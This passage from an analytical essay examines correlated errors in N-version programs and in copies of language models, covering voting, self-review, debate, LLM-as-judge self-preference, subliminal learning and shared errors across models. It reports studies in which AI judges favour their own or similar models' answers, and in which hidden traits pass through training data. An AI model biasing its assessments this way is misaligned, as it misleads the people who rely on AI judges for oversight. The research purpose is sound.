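If failures were independent, the probability of a joint failure would be p². The additional term, Var(θ), is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in practice. They illustrated this with two coins that each have a 40 per cent chance of landing tails in one setting and a 60 per cent chance in another. If the setting is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time overall. The coins don't affect each other, but both land tails 26 per cent of the time instead of 25 because they share the same setting.

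Even mild variation in how difficult the inputs are can mean that a vote needs many more programs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, programs fail on average on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no more than a tenth of the programmers get any given input wrong. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough to bring the majority's failure rate below one in a billion. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, it takes 17.

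The theory also shows that, with enough programs, a majority vote is almost always right on inputs that fewer than half of the programmers get wrong, and almost always wrong on inputs that more than half get wrong. As programs are added, the failure rate therefore approaches the share of inputs for which θ exceeds one half.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption with real programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately, 27 students at universities in Virginia and California each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already checked extensively.

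Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but some other students tested for only one of these. Having different teachers at different universities didn't prevent such mistakes, since all the shared faults the researchers had analysed involved programs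 from both universities. The most experienced programmer of real-time systems also made several of these mistakes.

Knight and Leveson had studied only one fairly small program, and they concluded that several versions might be less reliable than theory predicted, not that they were useless. Some proponents of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The question is topical again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports, language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program. If one model writes them all, the versions will share an author as well as a specification.

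Developing programs by deliberately different methods can help more than just developing them separately. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's theory to programs developed by different methods, where each method has its own pattern of hard inputs. The overlap between these patterns determines how often two programs fail together, compared with how often they would if their failures were independent. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the programs can fail together less often than independent ones would.

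### A worked example of a blind spot

Eckhardt and Lee's theory fits copies of a model better than it fits programmers, because copies are random draws from a single source. For copies, θ is the proportion that get a particular question wrong.

Suppose a model advises employers. Nine questions in ten are routine, and a copy errs on 5 per cent of them because its answers vary by chance. The tenth concerns people who cannot easily complain, such as cleaners whose wages are late. The model has a blind spot on these questions, and a copy gives an answer that a decent person would reject 80 per cent of the time. A single copy therefore errs on 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 80 = 12.5 per cent of all questions.

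An employer who wants better advice might ask several copies and follow the majority. For yes-or-no questions, the error rates are as follows:

| Copies voting | Errors on routine questions | Errors in the blind spot | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 89.6% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 94.2% | 9.5% |
| 101 | almost 0% | almost 100% | 10.0% |

The vote removes almost all the routine errors, which vary randomly from copy to copy, but it makes the shared error about the cleaner more consistent. Five copies do slightly better than 101, because five are enough to remove nearly all the routine errors, and adding more mostly outvotes the occasional right answer about the cleaner. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar pattern in one of their cases, where seven programs did better than any larger number.

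By making the error consistent, a vote may also make it harder to notice. An employer who asks a single copy about late wages on several occasions will probably get conflicting answers and may start to doubt them. If he asks a hundred and one copies and takes the majority answer, he gets the same bad answer every time. He can still find a warning in the vote counts, because about a fifth of the copies dissent on these questions, compared with a twentieth on routine ones. But if the copies erred 99 per cent of the time on these questions, they would agree more closely on them than on routine ones.

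In the example, the correlation between copies comes from variation in θ. Two copies both err with probability p² + Var(θ), so the correlation between their errors is ρ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p)). Here ρ is about 0.46, so no number of copies can count as more than 2.2 independent votes.

That figure does not determine how accurate the vote will be. The accuracy of a large group's vote depends on how many questions most members get wrong. Suppose two models both err on 30 per cent of questions, and the copies of each have a correlation of 0.4. Copies of the first model are always right on 48 per cent of questions and err 58 per cent of the time on the rest. Copies of the second are always wrong on 15 per cent of questions and err 18 per cent of the time on the rest. In both cases n_eff can never exceed 2.5. Yet a vote among many copies of the first model is wrong on 52 per cent of questions, much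 worse than the 30 per cent for a single copy, while a vote among many copies of the second is wrong on only 15 per cent. Kaniovski (2008) proves related results for juries, showing that under some patterns of dependence, enlarging a correlated jury can make it worse up to a certain size, while under others correlation makes no difference.

A majority vote among different models can be more accurate than one among copies if the models have different blind spots. Consider three models, each of which is always wrong on 10 per cent of questions and right on all others. If their blind spots are independent, two particular models are both wrong and the third is right on 0.9 per cent of questions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9). There are three such pairs, and all three models are wrong on another 0.1 per cent, so the majority is wrong on 2.8 per cent. If half of each blind spot is instead common to all three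 models, the majority is wrong on that common 5 per cent, plus another 0.8 per cent where the separate parts overlap by chance. The total is 5.8 per cent, about twice as high as before. Adding two more models of the same kind would reduce it to 5.1 per cent, but adding any number of them could not reduce it below 5 per cent.

Models with different weights can still share blind spots. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study what happens when a developer trains several models on the same data. Some errors come from random choices made in training, and retraining with new random choices can produce a model without them. Other errors come from the data. If the data includes nobody from some small group of qualified loan applicants, every model trained on it may reject such applicants, and retraining on the same data will not help much. Only measurement can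 show how much the blind spots of real models overlap.

### Argument and change in the voters

In all of these calculations, each member's chance of error is fixed, so a vote can correct a decision but cannot make any member less likely to err.

A group can do better than this arithmetic predicts if its members talk before they decide. Only 9 per cent of the students who tried Moshman and Geil's card puzzle alone solved it. At that rate, fewer than 1 per cent of the groups would have had a correct majority if they had voted without talking, but most of the groups that discussed the puzzle solved it. A student who understands the puzzle has only one vote, but in a discussion she can explain her answer until the others understand it too.

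In the terms of the theory, discussion changes θ. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, give a hypothetical case in which deliberation leaves every voter with at least an even chance of being right. Discussion can also make members less accurate, when a confident member talks the rest into a mistake. In either case, discussion usually makes the members' answers more alike, so a high correlation is less informative after a discussion than before one. If six students have all come to understand the puzzle, their perfect agreement is no reason to distrust them.

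In the example of the employers' adviser, one copy in five gives a decent answer about the cleaner's wages. That answer always loses a large vote, but in a discussion the copy might persuade the other four if it has a reason they can recognize and did not reach the right answer merely through chance variation in its wording.

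## What copies of one model can correct in each other

If one copy in five gives a decent answer about the cleaner's wages, the other four benefit only if they recognize it as better than their own. All five have the same weights, so that copy answered differently either by chance or because it received different text. If it noticed something in its instructions, it may well have a good reason to offer the others, but if it was merely lucky, it may not.

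### Where copies differ

A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a program then draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the draw is. At zero, the program always takes the most likely piece, and at higher settings it takes unlikely ones more often. Two copies given the same prompt can therefore produce different answers, since one early word can change everything that follows.

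Copies of one model can also be working with different text. One may be drafting letters in Hindi for a landlord while another advises a tenant in English, and such differences can change the model's judgements considerably.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, gave 13 models moral scenarios in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and asked whether the action in each was permissible. For one set of dilemmas, they compared the models' answers with the majority judgement of people answering in the same language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish and 0.32 in Hindi. Judged against those majorities, the same model can err often in one language and much less in another. Part of the gap may reflect a weaker command of Hindi, but a copy reading a case in English might still catch mistakes that a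 copy reading it in Hindi would make.

The reasons the models gave varied less than their verdicts. The researchers found that Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the best overall score, explained its verdicts mainly by weighing outcomes in five of the six languages, and mainly by appealing to duties in Hindi. Using a community's language did not reliably bring out that community's values. On dilemmas that Chinese annotators had judged, the models agreed with the annotators slightly more when they answered in Russian or English than when they answered in Chinese.

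Random draws and assigned roles seem to produce less variety. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, had several models review 742 books and compared the results with readers' reviews on Goodreads. They scored each review from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) and averaged the scores for each book. Only 2.8 per cent of books averaged above 0.95 in the human reviews, compared with 82.1 per cent in those by Llama 2's chat version. When the researchers told the model to write as one of ten particular people, its figure fell to 58.1 per cent, still about twenty times the human one. The same instruction lowered GPT-4's figure only from 100 to 97.6 per cent. Greatly raising the temperature made the text incoherent before it became as varied as the human reviews. At the most random setting, only about half of Llama 2's reviews passed a basic check for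 coherence.

The study looked at book reviews rather than moral judgments, and its models are now old. But it bears on the suggestion that a model's weights already contain the disagreements of the millions of people whose writing it learned from. Before its developers trained it to be a helpful chatbot, Llama 2 wrote reviews nearly as varied as people's, with 5.9 per cent of books averaging above 0.95. Most of that variety disappeared in the later training. So a model may learn from people who disagree and still give mostly one side's answer, because raters preferred it.

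Together, the two studies suggest that the claim about shared errors holds best for copies that work in the same language under similar instructions. A company running a hundred copies on one project would probably set them up this way by default.

### Taking a vote

In a method researchers call *self-consistency*, a developer runs a model several times on one question and takes the most common answer. This removes errors that vary from copy to copy but keeps those that most copies make. How much it helps depends on how many errors are of each kind.

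In *The Cost of Consensus*, a study mainly of debate, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) first had ten copies of a model answer each question separately. One of their tests, GSM-Hard, consists of arithmetic word problems with awkwardly large numbers. A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model by current standards, solved 25.6 per cent of them. If the copies had erred independently, at least one would have been right on about 95 per cent. Instead, at least one was right on 39.7 per cent, and all ten were wrong on the rest.

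The pattern is even clearer in Qwen3-8B, a *reasoning model*, which writes out its working at length before it answers. A single copy solved 70 per cent of a sample of these problems. If errors were independent, all ten copies would have failed together on about six problems in a million, but they failed together on a quarter of the sample. Some of those problems may have had a faulty official answer, which would also cause all ten copies to be marked wrong. On the other test, MMLU-Hard, a set of multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and accounting, a single copy was right 85 per cent of the time and all ten were wrong on 7 per cent of the questions.

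Voting raised Qwen3-8B's score only slightly, from 70 to 73 per cent on the arithmetic and from 85 to 86 per cent on the multiple-choice questions. With about a hundred questions in each sample, gains of that size could easily be luck. A higher temperature made the ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B more varied, but the share of arithmetic problems that at least one copy got right rose by only four points, to 43.7 per cent.

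These are questions of fact. Nobody seems to have made a similar measurement of how often ten copies make the same error about values, and there is no obvious reason to expect those errors to be more independent. Copies that share an error agree as closely as copies that are right, so the Gradient Institute's explainer *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating unanimity on novel or ambiguous questions as a possible warning sign.

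### Judging each other's work

A copy that reads and assesses another's answer might do better than a vote, which only counts answers. Developers already widely use models as judges, to score other models in tests and to provide rewards in training.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to choose between two summaries of a news article without saying who wrote them. Each model tended to choose its own. Quality alone cannot explain this. When two models judged the same pairs, each rated its own summaries higher relative to the other's than the other model did, so at least one of them must have been biased.

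Panickssery and colleagues suspected that the models favoured their own work because they could recognize it. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5 per cent of the time. As the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better at this, the models' preference for their own summaries also grew. In one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary bore their own name when the researchers swapped the labels. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference.

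A judge that prefers its own work may also be right, if its work is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated deserved preference from bias by using questions with checkable answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. For strong models, most of the preference was deserved. In mathematics, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer and only one of the two answers was right, its own was the right one 97 per cent of the time.

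But correction matters when the judge's own answer is wrong and the other is right. In those cases, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own answer 86 per cent of the time in mathematics and 73 per cent of the time on factual questions. Stronger models generally did worse on this measure than weaker ones. This makes sense because a strong model has already avoided the mistakes it can easily detect, leaving the ones it judges to be correct.

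For copies, this matters more than favouritism towards their own style. One copy will often find another's mistake convincing for the same reason that the other made it. The judges in this experiment already didn't know which answer was theirs, so hiding the author's name would not have helped. Hiding authorship does seem to help people, since many of Trouche and Mercier's participants rejected their own arguments when they thought a stranger had written them, though the tasks were very different.

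Chen and colleagues found that judges were less likely to stick to their own wrong answers when they wrote a long chain of reasoning before their verdict. A copy can therefore catch some of another copy's errors if it spends more effort on checking than the other spent on answering.

### Self-review and debate

Bertalanič and Fortuna's main experiment compared two ways of using that extra effort. In *self-review*, each of ten copies was asked to reconsider its own earlier answer. In *debate*, each copy also saw the other nine copies' answers, with a short extract of their reasoning. Both procedures lasted three rounds, counting the first answer, and ended with a vote. A third group of copies received reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether any effect of debate came from what the other copies had written or merely from having more text to read.

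The researchers tested three models. Qwen2.5-7B attempted 1,017 arithmetic problems, and every other combination of model and test used 100 questions. They ran everything three times. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model and test | One copy, one answer | Self-review | Unrelated reasoning | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 25.6 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 24.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 20.7 |
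| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 19.7 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 57.3 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, multiple choice | 53.7 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 46.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 45.0 |

Self-review helped in every case, and it helped a great deal on the arithmetic, partly because the first instruction had limited the working to four lines. A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B, given ten times the space and told to check its work, solved 43.5 per cent of the arithmetic problems without the review. Review also produced right answers that none of the copies had found at first. The share of problems that at least one of the ten copies got right rose from about 40 per cent to more than 60 per cent. So some of the problems that every copy first got wrong were ones the model could solve with more working.

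A value error can also result from haste. A copy that forgot to ask how the cleaner would pay her rent may think of it on a second look. But if training has left the model inclined to give her interests little weight, it will have the same inclination when it looks again.

Debate did worse than self-review in all six rows, although it used 2 to 3.5 times as much text. The best alternative to debate beat it by a statistically significant margin for Qwen and Ministral on both tests, but not for Llama. For Qwen on the arithmetic, reading about unrelated problems was more useful than reading what nine other copies wrote about the problem it was solving.

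The copies often gave up right answers. Copies of Ministral that had the right answer to an arithmetic problem gave it up 70 per cent of the time after reading the others' reasoning. In 96 of the 100 cases where Ministral succeeded with self-review but failed with debate, at least one copy had started with the right answer, and in 56, most of the copies had.

Debate also made the copies agree more without making them more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, an average of 90 per cent of the copies of Qwen2.5-7B agreed on an answer after debate, compared with 82 per cent after self-review. Self-review still produced the better answers, so judging the two methods by agreement would have favoured the worse one.

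In smaller tests of stronger models, copies of Qwen2.5-32B, about four times as large, scored 58.6 per cent on the arithmetic after debate and 63 per cent after self-review. Almost all the copies agreed by the end, and no team changed its answer in the last round. The one encouraging result came from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, which scored 90 per cent on the multiple-choice questions after debate, 87 per cent after self-review and 86 per cent with a simple vote, though a three-point lead on a hundred questions means little. On the arithmetic, debate scored slightly below both. Copies of this model rarely changed their answers, which protected them from bad arguments but presumably also kept them from accepting some good ones.

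All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the debate format was basic, with no assigned roles or encouragement to dissent. Each copy saw only about a hundred words of another's reasoning, which may be too few to follow a proof. Even so, the results differ sharply from those of Moshman and Geil's card puzzle, where a student who found the answer could usually persuade the others.

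It is tempting to blame the identical weights for this, but the experiment gives little support for that. Asch's participants had grown up in different families, and they also went along with a mistaken majority. If sameness were the main trouble, teams with two kinds of model should have done better, and in an appendix Bertalanič and Fortuna report a small test of this. They put five copies of one model with five of another and ran the same debate:

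| Mixed team and test | Mixed team | First model alone | Second model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama, arithmetic | 33.7 | 58.8 | 39.3 |
| Qwen and Llama, multiple choice | 48.3 | 60.7 | 45.0 |
| Llama and Ministral, arithmetic | 62.0 | 39.3 | 20.7 |
| Llama and Ministral, multiple choice | 48.0 | 45.0 | 62.0 |

The authors emphasize that the mixed teams usually did worse than a team of the better model. This comparison is demanding because half of each mixed team was the weaker model. On the multiple-choice questions, both mixed teams scored between their two member models. On the arithmetic, one mixed team did much better than either of its models, and the other did worse than both.

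The mixed team that did worst also started with oddly few right answers. Before any discussion, at least one of its ten members was right on only 19.3 per cent of the arithmetic problems, compared with 39.7 per cent for ten copies of Qwen and 45.3 per cent for ten of Llama. A team with five copies of each should not fall so far below both, so it may have been given harder problems, or there may have been a fault in the set-up. The appendix reports only a single run of 100 questions per test, which is too little to show whether mixing models helps. The results do suggest that mixing models does not by itself prevent conformity, since most members of the mixed teams also ended up with the majority's answer.

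### Copies that discuss moral dilemmas

Unlike the experiments so far, *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) used moral dilemmas, which have no answer key. It tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, on a standard collection of these dilemmas. In one type, which psychologists call personal, someone can save several people only by directly harming another, for example by pushing him to his death. A copy either rated the act alone or discussed it for six rounds with one or two other copies of the same model. Each copy in a group then reflected privately and gave a final rating from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (acceptable).

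In personal dilemmas, all six models approved of the harmful act more strongly after discussion, though for GPT-4.1 the change was clear only in groups of three. Across the models, discussion multiplied the odds of a more approving rating by about 1.8. It made no significant difference in impersonal dilemmas, where the harm is less direct, such as diverting a runaway trolley by pulling a switch.

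Whether this is a correction depends on the standard. Someone who thinks we should always save the greater number will see an improvement, while a hospital that forbids its doctors to sacrifice one patient for others will see an error that was weaker, or absent, when it tested a single copy. Either way, the group's judgement differed from the average of its members' first opinions, so a developer who tests copies one at a time can miss how they will behave together.

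The copies of each model had the same training and started with the same values, so the change must have come from the discussion or from thinking about the case for longer. The study cannot separate these explanations because it had no condition in which a lone copy reconsidered its rating six times. Bertalanič and Fortuna's results show how large the effect of reconsidering without discussion can be.

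Groups of people also become readier to accept such harms, so the effect does not require the members of a group to be the same. Keshmirian and colleagues cite research that found human groups do this because they give more weight to consequences. They argue that the models' reasons differ from this and from one another, but the evidence for that claim is less secure. For instance, the text reports that the models became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but most of the figures for individual models show them becoming less impartial.

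The study does not report a case in which one copy kept to a better view and persuaded the others. Such cases may have occurred, but the average shifted in the same direction in all six models, which looks more like a group drifting together. The citizens of Boulder and Colorado Springs also changed their views after talking to like-minded people, and those two shifts would not both count as corrections.

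### When one copy's output trains another

Discussion between copies doesn't change their weights, so at best it corrects a decision. A copy can affect the weights only if a developer uses its output as training data, which developers often do because text from a model is cheap. If copies could reliably spot their own model's faults, training on their criticisms could correct the model itself. But training on copies' output can also pass on faults, sometimes in a form that no reader would notice.

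The phenomenon is called *subliminal learning*, and Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment as follows:

1. The experimenters tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. They have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and throw out any reply that contains anything else.
3. They train another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
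4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" much more often than before.

A rough explanation is that the teacher's love of cats slightly alters which numbers it produces. Training the student to imitate those numbers also moves its weights towards whatever produced the pattern in the teacher. This works only if the same adjustment has the same side effects in both models. The original explanation therefore required teacher and student to start from the same weights, as copies do, according to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026).

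In this experiment, the teacher's love of cats came from its prompt, not its weights, so other copies did not have it. Training then put it into the student's weights, so every copy of the student would have it. In principle, a quirk that one copy picked up from its instructions could spread to every copy of the next model, and a second copy that checked the training data would see only numbers.

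It is unclear how often this would happen in practice. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several of OpenAI's models, but *Subliminal Steering* (2026) notes that it does not occur robustly for all biases, models and training methods. Nief and colleagues found it in two small models but not in a third. In their experiments, the effect also depended on LoRA, a popular shortcut in which developers leave the original weights unchanged and train a much smaller set of numbers to add to them. The effect was strongest when this set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights.

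The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. In one case, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent of answers with the prompt used in training and 12.9 per cent without it. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact. That seems fair for the small models whose training they could inspect. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so the researchers could not check whether the same explanation holds for its models.

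*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences also pass between models that handle images, and that students pick up some of the teacher's wording. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* cites a study by Draganov and colleagues in which a set of concise answers carried biases even between different families of model, and none of the defences they tried could reliably detect those biases in the data. If that result holds up, using a different developer's model as the teacher would not fully protect against this. For now, the case against letting copies train their own successors rests more on the open content of the training examples than on hidden signals. For instance, a model that sees nothing wrong with late wages will write examples that present them as acceptable.

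### Many voices in one model

If shard theory is right that different situations activate different values, or "shards", in a model, two copies in different situations may act on different values. A developer might therefore get useful disagreement from a single set of weights by giving one copy the role of employer, another the role of cleaner and a third the role of labour inspector.

Some of the evidence supports the idea that copies of one model can correct each other. In Farid and colleagues' study, models reached quite different verdicts in different languages, so the text a copy receives can change what it judges permissible as well as how it phrases its opinion. In Chen and colleagues' study, models acting as judges rejected more of their own wrong answers when they reasoned at length, so a model can sometimes correct errors it makes on a quick reading.

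Assigning a role may change a model's output much less than one would hope. In the book reviews, Llama 2 became somewhat less gushing when it wrote as somebody else, and GPT-4 hardly changed. Bertalanič and Fortuna expect that giving copies of one model different roles would mostly change their style and leave them with the same errors, though they describe this as speculation that still needs testing. They also worry that copies told to dissent would attack right answers as well as wrong ones.

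A copy given the role of labour inspector will find fault with the employer whether or not he has done anything wrong, because the role calls for it. Its objection is therefore informative only if someone can tell whether it is a good one. If another copy judges the objection, that copy has the same weights as the one that overlooked the cleaner. It may do better with the objection in front of it, since recognizing a good argument is often easier than thinking of one. But Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer 86 per cent of the time when it was shown beside the right one, which is reason for doubt.

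Somebody also has to think of the right roles for the copies to play. An employer who suspects that he is treating his cleaner badly can ask a copy to give her side of the story. If neither he nor the model's developers suspect anything, nobody will write that prompt. People who grew up differently object to things nobody has asked them about, whereas a simulated critic mostly answers the question it receives. Developers could look for more objections by having copies speak for everyone a decision affects.

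Simulated disagreement seems most useful when a person reads it. A copy can easily write the best case for the cleaner, the tenant or the competitor, and a reader whose values differ from the model's may see the force of an argument that other copies would dismiss. Nemeth found that sincere dissenters stimulate a group more than devil's advocates do, which is a reason to expect a copy's case for the cleaner to help less than hearing from the cleaner herself. But she often isn't there to speak, and a copy arguing for her may still mention the rent she has to pay on Friday.

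## Whether different models make the same mistakes

A company that distrusts a panel of copies can replace some of them with models from other developers. How much this helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes, which researchers have studied by comparing hundreds of models. Whether models share moral judgements needs separate evidence, because almost all of these comparisons used questions with checkable answers.

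### Counting shared wrong answers

Raw agreement between two models is a poor measure of shared error. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81 per cent of questions, so they will agree at least that often. Researchers therefore look only at wrong answers, or subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. With four options, models that picked among the three wrong ones at random would agree a third of the time. The data come from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The last three rows of the table come from a regression, which estimates how much each feature adds while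 holding the others fixed.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected by chance when both are wrong | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Actual agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models well above average in accuracy (by one standard deviation) | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

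Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance predicts. Pairs from different developers agreed less, but only by a few points, so most of the excess remained. The effect of accuracy is more worrying for anyone assembling a panel, because the most accurate models' errors coincide most. Even so, different models are much less alike than copies, since two copies at temperature zero would normally choose the same wrong option every time.

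In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs suited 30 jobs. No official answers exist, so Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the pairs themselves and measured how far each model's ratings deviated from their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these deviations had a correlation of about 0.65.

They then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If all the employers use one model, three-quarters of applicants get no interview anywhere. With 20 employers who each pick a model at random, about a fifth get none. If the 20 employers instead ranked applicants independently and at random, the figure would be 0.3 per cent. Random ranking is not an ideal, because some applicants really are unsuitable. The comparison suggests that using different models gives many applicants a second chance but still leaves a sizeable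 group whom every model rejects.

### CAPA, a measure that allows for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, took the other approach and subtracted chance agreement. Their measure, *chance adjusted probabilistic agreement* or CAPA, also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, and not just its final choice. It has three steps:

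1. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same option, and add up the products over all the options. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, c_obs.
2. Let p₁ and p₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and let k be the number of options. The agreement expected from independent models is c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × the average of 1/(k − 1).
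3. CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

CAPA is 0 for models that agree only as much as their accuracy predicts and 1 for models that agree completely. Suppose two models are always certain of their answers and each gets 80 per cent of four-option questions right. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If they give the same answer 75 per cent of the time, CAPA is about 0.28.

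Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the group, the more similar its models were. This held in all 14 subjects of one large test, MMLU-Pro, and in most tasks in another.

The same researchers found that differences between models helped when one trained another. They used small models to label examples, then trained larger models on those labels. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model improved more on tasks where its errors differed more from the small model's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after they controlled for the gap in accuracy between the two models. This is a small example of one model correcting another model itself, rather than only a decision it made.

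### Judges that favour similar models

Developers who know that a model favours its own work often use a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues tested whether this removes the bias. Nine models marked exam answers from up to 39 other models, without access to the official answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation is fair, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for all nine judges.

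In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be right, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet when the questions were multiple choice, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent.

Goel and colleagues compare AI judges that favor similar models to recruiters who prefer applicants like themselves. A judge may also accept a wrong answer because it makes the same mistake, as copies of one model often do. Kim and colleagues found this when they graded other models against one model's answers. Doing so raised the scores of weaker models that shared its mistakes, especially those from the same company. Adding more judges only partly helps. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, cites work by Pombal and colleagues in which a panel reduced but did not eliminate the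 judges' preference for their own answers.

### Evidence from newer models

The newest models in both large studies date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them several times. No one seems to have repeated either study in full, but several papers report searches for shared errors in models from 2026.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models, including GPT-5.5. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, so no vote among them could get those problems right. That rate is about twice what the correlations between pairs of models predicted, which suggests that pairwise correlations can understate how often a whole group fails together. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be between 3 and 8 per cent. Some of the 17 may also have faulty official answers.

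*The Future of Facts* (2026) compares Gemini 3 Flash with GPT 5.4 as checkers of factual statements. On all three of its datasets, the two models were wrong together more often than chance predicts. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), agreement beyond chance rose from 0.056 between two models from 2024 to 0.178 between two models from 2026, compared with 0.040 among human readers. The newer models were also mostly the larger ones, so the study cannot separate the effect of date from that of size. It also measures agreement, and models can agree because they are right. The newer models agreed more with the human readers too. An earlier version of the paper claimed that they didn't, but that claim was withdrawn after it was measured.

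### Forecasts

Events determine the correct answers to forecasting questions, so a test that uses them doesn't rely on an answer key that could contain mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. He defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. They stayed about the same when he removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

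Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.2 independent ones by the formula for the effective number of votes (Spiro gives 1.3). He contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that other researchers have found among people.

That contrast probably exaggerates the difference, because every forecaster's error is measured against the same outcome. If two strangers each give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, both are 50 percentage points too low when it lands heads and 50 too high when it lands tails. Their errors have a correlation of 1, although neither has made a mistake. When an event surprises everyone, all the forecasts miss in the same direction. A fair comparison would need the correlation between individual people on the same 568 questions, which Spiro doesn't report.

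Other results in the study are better evidence that the models share a fault. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. They also did much worse than the combined forecast of Metaculus users. On a scale where 0 is perfect and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25, the users scored 0.084 and the best model 0.161. Many of the models' errors were therefore avoidable, at least for a crowd that could follow the news while a question was open.

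### Open-ended answers

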